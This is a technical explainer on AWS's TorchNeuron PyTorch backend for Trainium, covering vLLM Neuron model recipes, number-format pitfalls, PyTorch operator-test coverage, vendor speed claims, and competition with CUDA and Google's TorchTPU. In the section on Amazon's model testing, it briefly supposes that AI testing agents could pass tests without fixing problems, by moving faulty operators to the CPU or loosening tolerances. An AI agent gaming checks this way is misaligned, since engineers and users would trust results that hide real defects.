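Since October, the default route has lowered the graph to StableHLO through PyTorch's native compilation, as TorchNeuron does. A team can now train and serve a model on the same backend, which leaves fewer possible causes to check if training and serving give different results. The new route also saves captured graphs to disk, which makes restarts faster. In Neuron 2.33, users could still switch back to XLA by setting the variable `VLLM_NEURON_BACKEND`.

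The GPT-OSS recipe's feature table lists `torch.compile` with the XLA backend as supported and has no entry for the native route. The row is probably out of date, since AWS reports large GPT-OSS improvements in the same release that changed the default. A team upgrading a GPT-OSS server should still compare the server's answers before and after the switch.

### Models with a vLLM Neuron recipe

In July, AWS had recipes only for GPT-OSS and Qwen3-VL. By November, AWS's *vLLM Neuron Plugin (Beta) Documentation* listed six:

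| Model | What it does | Chips | Default model runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | Generates text | Trainium2 and 3 | V2 |
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | Generates text, with a mixture of experts | Trainium2 and 3 | V1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Generates text | Trainium2 and 3 | V2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Answers questions about images and text | Trainium2 and 3 | V1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | Turns text into vectors for search | Trainium2 and 3 | V1 |
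| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Transcribes speech | Trainium2 | V1 |

The model runner prepares the inputs, runs the model and picks the next token. Version 1 prepares the inputs on the host for every step. Version 2 keeps the state of each request on the chip and does the whole step in one compiled graph. Version 2 is the default only for dense text models, which use all their parameters for every token. Even for these models, the server goes back to version 1 for several common features, including LoRA, speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check) and outputs that must follow a fixed format such as JSON. A benchmark of plain text generation may therefore not predict the speed of a service that uses these features.

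AWS's *Qwen3-VL (Dense) Model Recipe* (2026) lists reading text in images, analysing documents and comparing several images among the tasks it covers.

Even within one recipe, support can vary by chip, as it does for GPT-OSS. OpenAI published the model with its expert parameters in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. vLLM Neuron can use MXFP4 only on Trainium3. On Trainium2, the plug-in runs the model in bfloat16, so the parameters of the 120B version take up about 240 GB and need at least three chips. In MXFP4 they take up roughly 65 GB, less than half the memory of one Trainium3 chip. AWS publishes accuracy scores for the 120B model only in MXFP4, so Trainium2 users have no official figures to compare their results with.

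The recipe also has a known issue on Trainium3, where storing the KV cache in an 8-bit format can make some requests fail with an HTTP 500 error. Retrying a failed request works. AWS traces the error to a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel operations. Setting `VLLM_NEURON_ATTN_MASK_TORCH=1` avoids the error by replacing an NKI kernel with ordinary PyTorch code.

To run a model outside the table in vLLM Neuron, someone has to write and register a version of it, because the plug-in contains its own code for each architecture. A model that runs on TorchNeuron through Transformers doesn't automatically run in the plug-in. In August, AWS released instructions that let an AI coding agent port a Hugging Face model to vLLM Neuron.

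### Video and image generation

vLLM Omni Neuron is a separate plug-in for models that generate images or video. AWS released it as a beta on 30 September and moved it to native `torch.compile` in October. It supports two versions of Wan2.2, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. One makes a video from a text description, and the other starts from an image.

Wan2.2 is a diffusion model, so it starts with random noise and runs a large network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. For a given video size and length, every step uses tensors of the same shape, so the server can reuse its compiled programs. This suits Trainium better than text generation, where the sequence grows with every token. Each step uses about 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB in bfloat16. That is more than the 24 GB available to each pair of Trainium2 cores, so the model has to be split.

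The new plug-in covers only part of what the older software did. In August, AWS's *AI Inference on Neuron* directed users of Flux, a family of image models, to NxD Inference, which AWS is withdrawing from Trainium2 and Trainium3. vLLM Omni Neuron doesn't list Flux. Flux users can try running the models through Diffusers or use SGLang-Neuron, which AWS released as a public preview on 12 November.

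SGLang is another open-source server for AI models, and its Trainium plug-in runs on TorchNeuron. The preview supports different models on each chip:

| Chip | Type of model | Supported models |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | Language models | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3 |
| Trainium2 | Image and video models | FLUX.1-dev, Wan2.2 A14B |

AWS lists the models together, and this table groups them by what AWS says each chip runs. For language models, the preview can process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips, so an operator can add capacity for whichever step is slower. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers, have no vLLM Neuron recipe, so a team that wants to serve either on Trainium has to use preview software or write its own port.

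### Number formats and their traps

TorchNeuron accepts PyTorch's usual number formats, but doesn't always compute in the format that the program specifies.

| Format | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number | Support in TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | Runs as float32 |
| float32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Native |
| float16 | 0.001 | 65,504 | Native |
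| bfloat16 | 0.008 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Native, and the baseline for training |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.125 | 448 | Trainium3 only |
| int64 | 1 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | Native for some operators |

Complex numbers, smaller integers and true/false values also work natively.

Bfloat16 covers almost the same range as float32, so large values rarely overflow, but its low precision is a problem if a program stores its parameters in it. Suppose a parameter is about 0.1 and the optimizer adds 0.0001. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so the result rounds back to the old value. The usual remedy is to keep the parameters in float32 and use `torch.autocast`.

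Scientific programs are more likely to have trouble with float64. Take two times in seconds since 1970, a common way to store dates:

```python
t = torch.tensor([1_796_000_000, 1_796_000_050],
                 dtype=torch.float64, device="neuron")
print(t[1] - t[0])       # 50 in float64, 0 in float32
```

At this size, float32 can represent only every 128th whole number, so both times round to the same value. The program should subtract a starting time on the CPU before it moves the data to the chip. Simulations that depend on float64 throughout are poorly suited to Trainium.

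Large integers have a similar trap, because of the Neuron Compiler's default conversion from 64 to 32 bits.

AWS's statements about FP8 seem to conflict. Its TorchNeuron overview says FP8 and MXFP8 (in which small blocks of numbers share a scale) require Trainium3, but vLLM Neuron supports 8-bit parameters on Trainium2. This may be because the chips use different versions of FP8, whose largest value is 240 on Trainium2 and 448 on Trainium3. PyTorch's standard FP8 type, `float8_e4m3fn`, also goes up to 448. vLLM Neuron adjusts the limit of its 8-bit KV cache to each chip, whereas ordinary PyTorch programs rely on the standard type working as usual.

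The difference can affect results. With a scale of 1, a value of 300 becomes 240 on Trainium2 and 288 on Trainium3. A well-prepared model comes with scales that keep its values in range. If the scales for an 8-bit KV cache are missing, vLLM Neuron uses a scale of 1, which AWS warns reduces accuracy. The 8-bit cache takes about half the memory of a bfloat16 one, but it doesn't speed up attention arithmetic, which still runs in bfloat16.

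### What was missing

The largest gap is that TorchNeuron doesn't run on first-generation Trainium or Inferentia2 chips. The serving plug-in, vLLM Neuron, has smaller gaps. It can't use pipeline parallelism for GPT-OSS, and it stops with an error at start-up if a model's parameters are in the `compressed-tensors` format, which many developers use to publish smaller versions of language models.

Some of AWS's pages list broader support than its recipes do. The installation guide for machine images lists vLLM support for Llama 2, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, along with 8-bit integer parameters. None of these models has a vLLM Neuron recipe, and the plug-in's feature guide lists only FP8 and MXFP4 for compressed parameters. The installation guide's list probably dates from the older plug-in, since the same page still has an example with `torch_neuronx.trace`. The recipe pages are the safer guide for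 choosing a model.

AWS updated the kit soon after the launch with Neuron 2.33.1, dated 11 November. The documentation home page lists it as the current release, but AWS announced no new models, features or known issues for it on the news page. It was probably a small maintenance release, and the SGLang preview a day later mattered more to TorchNeuron users.

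## What evidence is there that TorchNeuron is correct and fast?

There is more evidence that TorchNeuron gives correct results than that it is fast. AWS runs PyTorch's own operator tests on it and publishes the results with each release. The clearest speed comparison with GPUs comes from one customer, the speech company Deepgram. AWS's figures for language models only compare new Amazon software with old.

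### How PyTorch's operator tests work

PyTorch's developers maintain a large test suite for the ATen operators. For each operator, the suite has sample inputs and a list of the number formats the operator accepts, and generates separate tests for different combinations. Chipmakers can run these tests on their own devices, and AWS says it uses them to validate both forward and backward passes.

A forward test of `torch.mm` works roughly as follows:

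1. The test creates two small matrices and multiplies them on the chip.
2. It computes a reference answer, usually on the CPU.
3. It compares the two answers and fails if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

By default, PyTorch's comparison function tolerates a relative error of 0.00013% for float32 and 1.6% for bfloat16, plus a tiny absolute error.

Backward passes are harder to test on Trainium. PyTorch's usual tool, `gradcheck`, measures a slope by moving an input up and down by ε = 10⁻⁶, then compares that slope with the gradient from the backward pass. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, it computes

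(f(1 + ε) − f(1 − ε)) / 2ε

TorchNeuron runs float64 as float32, so `gradcheck` with its default settings would reject a correct gradient. For example, when the exact gradient is 2, float32 rounding can make `gradcheck`'s numerical estimate about 1.967. That is an error of 1.7%, and `gradcheck` allows about 0.1%. Amazon therefore has to test gradients another way, most likely by comparing them with the CPU's, but its overview of TorchNeuron doesn't explain the method.

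### The tests that Amazon skips

Some figures from AWS's release notes appear in Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026). They come from a run of PyTorch's suite in August, two months before the public beta:

| Outcome | Tests (approximate) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped under PyTorch's normal eligibility rules | 30,000 | 19% |
| Skipped because the operator has no native Trainium version | 22,000 | 14% |
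| Skipped by Amazon for other reasons | 17,000 | 11% |
| Not skipped | 85,000 | 55% |

PyTorch's own rules exclude 30,000 of the tests, and Amazon skipped about 31% of the rest. The total also doesn't give a pass rate, because the 85,000 tests in the last row can include failures.

It makes sense to skip operators that have no Trainium version. They run on the CPU in eager mode, so a test would compare the CPU with itself and pass. Counting such passes would make TorchNeuron look better than it is.

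The 22,000 skipped tests also cover far fewer than 22,000 operators. If an operator accepts eight number formats and the suite tests each in ten ways, that operator has 80 tests. As Frontier points out, the skipped tests don't measure how often real programs fail. A team whose model uses only common operators may never need a missing one, but a team that needs sparse tensors, which store only the non-zero values, may be unable to use the beta at all.

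### What a pass leaves open

Many of the suite's sample tensors have dimensions of only 5, 10 or 20, so they fit in a single Tensor Engine tile. A layer with thousands of columns needs a loop over many tiles, and the suite could miss a compiler bug in that loop.

The tolerances can hide errors too. Suppose a bug makes a bfloat16 operator return results that are always 1% too small. It would pass the default check. But if a model scales its data with that operator 32 times in a row, the final result is 0.99³² ≈ 0.72 times the right value. (This bug is invented, and real models contain normalization layers that would hide or correct some of it.)

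Nor do tests of single operators show that `torch.compile` combines them correctly, or that cores exchange the right data during distributed training. The way to find such errors is to run whole models. The following code compares a model on Trainium with the same model on the CPU, including its gradients:

```python
import copy

reference = MyModel().eval()                     # on the CPU
candidate = copy.deepcopy(reference).to("neuron")

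expected = reference(inputs)
loss_fn(expected, targets).backward()

actual = candidate(inputs.to("neuron"))
loss_fn(actual, targets.to("neuron")).backward()

torch.testing.assert_close(actual.cpu(), expected, rtol=1e-3, atol=1e-4)
for p, q in zip(reference.parameters(), candidate.parameters()):
    torch.testing.assert_close(q.grad.cpu(), p.grad, rtol=1e-3, atol=1e-4)
```

The call to `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly removes values during training and would make the two results differ. The tolerances are a starting point, and a bfloat16 model needs looser ones. It's worth repeating the comparison with `torch.compile`, and with inputs as large as those in the real job.

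Comparing a language model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next words, is a better test than comparing the text it generates. If the two most likely next words have scores of 10.02 and 10.01, a harmless rounding difference can swap them, and every later word may then differ. In August, AWS added a tool to vLLM Neuron that compares logits and can also capture intermediate tensors to help find where two runs first diverge.

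### Amazon's tests on whole models

Schultz writes that Amazon tests TorchNeuron on "hundreds of thousands of AI models on every build". Amazon Science describes the evaluation as "thorough" and "driven by agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own.

The scale of Amazon's testing is believable. Chen and Patel report that Amazon allocates up to 80,000 physical NeuronCores to automated quality control, which would be 10,000 chips at eight cores each. Assuming Amazon tests 300,000 models and each needs one core for ten minutes, the whole run would take under 40 minutes using all 80,000 cores.

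It's less clear how varied those models are. Many published models are fine-tuned versions of the same few designs, with different parameter values but identical operators and shapes, so testing a thousand versions of Llama 3 8B would mostly repeat the same test. The number of distinct architectures, and the share that pass, would be more informative than the number of models.

The agents probably do more than start the tests. AWS publishes instructions for having an AI coding agent port a model to vLLM Neuron, and another set for checking whether the ported model is equivalent to the original. Amazon may use similar agents internally to prepare models, run them and trace failures. Chen and Patel also credit "agentic coding" with helping the Neuron team progress quickly.

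Agents make it practical to check far more models than engineers could by hand. But an agent might pass a test without fixing the problem, for example by moving a faulty operator to the CPU or loosening a tolerance. PyTorch's test suite is useful here because Amazon didn't write it.

Some failures still got past Amazon's checks, such as the wrong results in attention and `torch.prod` that AWS fixed in October. So users still can't safely skip their own comparison, even though Amazon's test programme is large.

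Amazon's engineers have also demonstrated training by running the same script on Trainium and on a "conventional chip", changing only the device setting. According to Schultz, the model "learned the same things at the same rate". This is good evidence that the forward pass, gradients and optimizer work together, since a serious error in any of them would normally show up in the loss. But Schultz doesn't name the model or the other chip. "Rate" could mean progress per hour, which would measure speed, but progress per training step is the more natural reading in a demonstration of correctness.

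### What the speed figures compare

| Workload | Reported gain | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram's speech processing | About 60% more audio per dollar | Deepgram's existing GPUs | Frontier, citing the launch post |
| Serving GPT-OSS-120B, October | Up to 2.5 times the throughput | Neuron 2.32 | AWS |
| Serving Qwen3-VL-32B, October | Up to 38% more throughput | Neuron 2.32 | AWS |
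| Serving GPT-OSS, August | Up to 50% more throughput | The previous vLLM Neuron release | AWS |
| Serving Qwen3-VL-32B, August | Up to 25% more throughput | The previous vLLM Neuron release | AWS |

Only the first row compares Trainium with a GPU. The others show how much Amazon's software improved on Amazon's own chips.

### Deepgram's result

Deepgram measured how many seconds of audio it could process per dollar. Processing 60% more audio per dollar cuts the cost per second by 37.5%, because each second costs 1/1.6 = 62.5% as much.

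The figure combines speed and price, so Trainium could reach it without being faster than the GPUs. A server that handles 20% less audio per hour but costs half as much to rent would give the same result (0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6).

Frontier adds that Deepgram reached this figure after working with AWS for several months. The figure shows what Trainium can do with careful tuning, but a team that only changes the device name shouldn't expect the same. The comparison may also favour Trainium if Deepgram's GPU software didn't get the same attention in those months, or if the GPUs were an older model.

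Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the size of the bill. Suppose a port costs $300,000 in engineering time and then saves 37.5%. A company that spends $1 million a year on GPUs gets its money back in just under ten months. One that spends $100,000 a year would need eight years, by which time it will have replaced both the chips and the model. (The costs are invented.)

### Throughput of vLLM Neuron

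TorchNeuron may not account for all of the GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-VL-32B gains that AWS announced alongside it, because several other things changed between Neuron 2.32 and 2.33. The plug-in moved from vLLM 0.24 to 0.29, and Amazon's kernel library gained a folder of kernels tuned for GPT-OSS and Gemma 4. AWS also made version 2 of the plug-in's model runner the default for supported dense models, but that probably doesn't explain the gain for GPT-OSS-120B, which is a mixture-of-experts model.

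A user with Neuron 2.33 can separate some of these effects by running the same server twice, once with the default setting and once with `VLLM_NEURON_BACKEND` set to the XLA route. Both runs use the same vLLM version, and the main difference is how the graph reaches the compiler.

If the maximum speedups from August and October apply to the same settings, GPT-OSS-120B became up to 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times as fast in the three months after vLLM Neuron's first release, and Qwen3-VL-32B became up to 1.25 × 1.38, or about 1.7, times as fast. Gains this large suggest that the July version left much of the chip's speed unused, but we can't tell from them how much is still unused.

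A ratio of new to old software can't rank Trainium against a GPU either. If a server went from 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second, it would overtake a GPU server that produces 2,000 and still trail one that produces 4,000. To compare them, a buyer needs the actual throughput and the price:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly price / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At $20 an hour and 5,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $1.11. The two servers should run the same model at similar accuracy and answer each user equally quickly, since a server can often raise its total throughput by batching more requests and making each user wait longer. AWS's announcement doesn't give these details for its "up to" figures.

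AWS also says that vLLM Omni Neuron generates Wan2.2 videos faster than before on both Trainium2 and Trainium3, but gives no number.

### Other customers and outside tests

Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) repeats Amazon's count of more than 30 early customers. A customer count is weak evidence of speed, because companies may be testing the chips or receiving help from Amazon. The named examples are more useful:

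- Cartesia, the voice AI company, is still writing NKI kernels for the layers that matter most for speed, according to Frontier, so the compiler's output evidently wasn't fast enough for all of its model.
- The Lieber Institute for Brain Development uses TorchNeuron to explore AI models that could speed up or replace expensive simulations of molecules. Schultz presents this as exploration and gives no speed figure.

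Anthropic is a much larger user of the hardware. Chen and Patel report that it uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers for later training. This is strong evidence that the chips work at scale, but weaker evidence about TorchNeuron, because they describe TorchNeuron as aimed at everyone who "isn't a frontier-lab kernel engineer".

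Their own test is the most substantial outside account. They liked the eager mode and found Neuron Explorer "way better" than Nvidia's and AMD's profilers. That is high praise from a firm that regularly tests all three companies' hardware, but a profiler helps engineers find slow code and doesn't make the chip faster. They promised a separate article with small, targeted speed tests of Trainium3.

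Anyone can add to this evidence through Hugging Face's lookup of popular models. Corvoysier explains that each entry gives a run's result, number of cores, total time and peak memory use, and a script for repeating it. For measuring speed, a second run is better because the caches are warm. PyTorchKR's detailed guide, by contrast, is based on Amazon's and Hugging Face's documents, and its writer hadn't run TorchNeuron on a Trainium instance.

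### How Google's TorchTPU compares

Google's TorchTPU gives its TPUs the same kind of native PyTorch support. Amazon and Google had both relied on PyTorch/XLA before. PyTorchKR sees the two projects as part of a trend in which chipmakers add a device to PyTorch instead of building a separate framework.

| | TorchNeuron | TorchTPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch slot | PrivateUse1 | PrivateUse1 |
| Ordinary eager mode | Runs operators separately | Runs operators separately ("Strict Eager") |
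| Fusion in eager mode | Adaptive Eager Execution, off by default in Neuron 2.33 | "Fused Eager" |
| Compiler behind `torch.compile` | Neuron Compiler | XLA |
| Language for custom kernels | NKI | Pallas |

The biggest difference is in the compiler. XLA compiles a TPU program to machine code, whereas Amazon uses XLA only to simplify the graph before its own compiler does the rest. A model with custom NKI kernels also needs new ones to run on a TPU.

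Google reports that Fused Eager is 50% to more than 100% faster than Strict Eager. This shows that fusion can greatly increase speed on a chip that has to compile every operator, so Amazon's similar feature could plausibly bring a real gain too. But the size of the gain depends on the model and on how long each chip takes to start a program, so Google's figure can't replace a measurement on Trainium. Like AWS's vLLM figures, it compares a company's software only with itself.

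Chen and Patel report that AWS hired the lead of Google's native PyTorch project for TPUs to do the same work for Trainium. This may partly explain why the two designs are similar, though PyTorch's extension points would have made them more alike anyway.

### Does this weaken CUDA's hold?

Supporters say TorchNeuron removes a barrier that kept developers from considering Trainium. Chen and Patel call the move to native PyTorch a "major course correction" and expect it to "meaningfully broaden" the use of Trainium3. They argue that researchers had avoided the chips because trying an idea meant relearning how to write a training loop. Schultz argues more broadly that easy switching between chips forces chipmakers to compete on price and speed.

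Frontier is more doubtful. It argues that a model written in standard PyTorch was never really locked to Nvidia, so making it portable solves the easier part of the problem. The harder part is what a company has built around the model over the years:

- custom CUDA and Triton kernels, including fast versions of attention
- serving software and assumptions about how GPUs communicate
- choices of number format, and the tests that confirm they are accurate enough
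- knowledge of how its own GPU fleet behaves and fails

TorchNeuron can't carry any of this over automatically. Frontier also notes that Amazon controls the Trainium hardware, the compiler, the runtime and the cloud capacity. A company that tunes its software for Trainium may therefore become less dependent on Nvidia's software but more dependent on a single cloud provider, whereas Nvidia's GPUs are available from many clouds and for purchase.

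Chen and Patel disagree with Frontier less than the headlines suggest. Chen and Patel are more enthusiastic, but they still write that Trainium is "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity, and Frontier calls TorchNeuron a practical advance. The two sides differ mainly on how much of the work of switching to Trainium is in ordinary PyTorch code, which varies by customer.

Chen and Patel distinguish inference from research. A company serving a model may keep the same architecture for months, so it can tune a few kernels once and keep using them. A research team may try a new form of attention every week and need each one to run well immediately. Research teams therefore benefit most from CUDA's large collection of kernels and experienced users, and are hurt most by TorchNeuron's missing operators. Nvidia's dominance is likely to weaken first in inference with standard models, where Trainium was already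 strongest.

Open-sourcing TorchNeuron could change this over time. Outside developers wrote many of the libraries that make CUDA useful, and Amazon needs a similar community for Trainium. With the code public, outsiders can add operators and fix bugs without waiting for Amazon, although they can't yet do the same for the Neuron Compiler, which is closed.

Even customers who stay with Nvidia could gain. If a company's own tests matched Deepgram's, a GPU supplier would have to cut its price by 37.5% to offer the same work per dollar. The company could use that result to negotiate, provided it had already ported enough of its code to make the threat of leaving credible.
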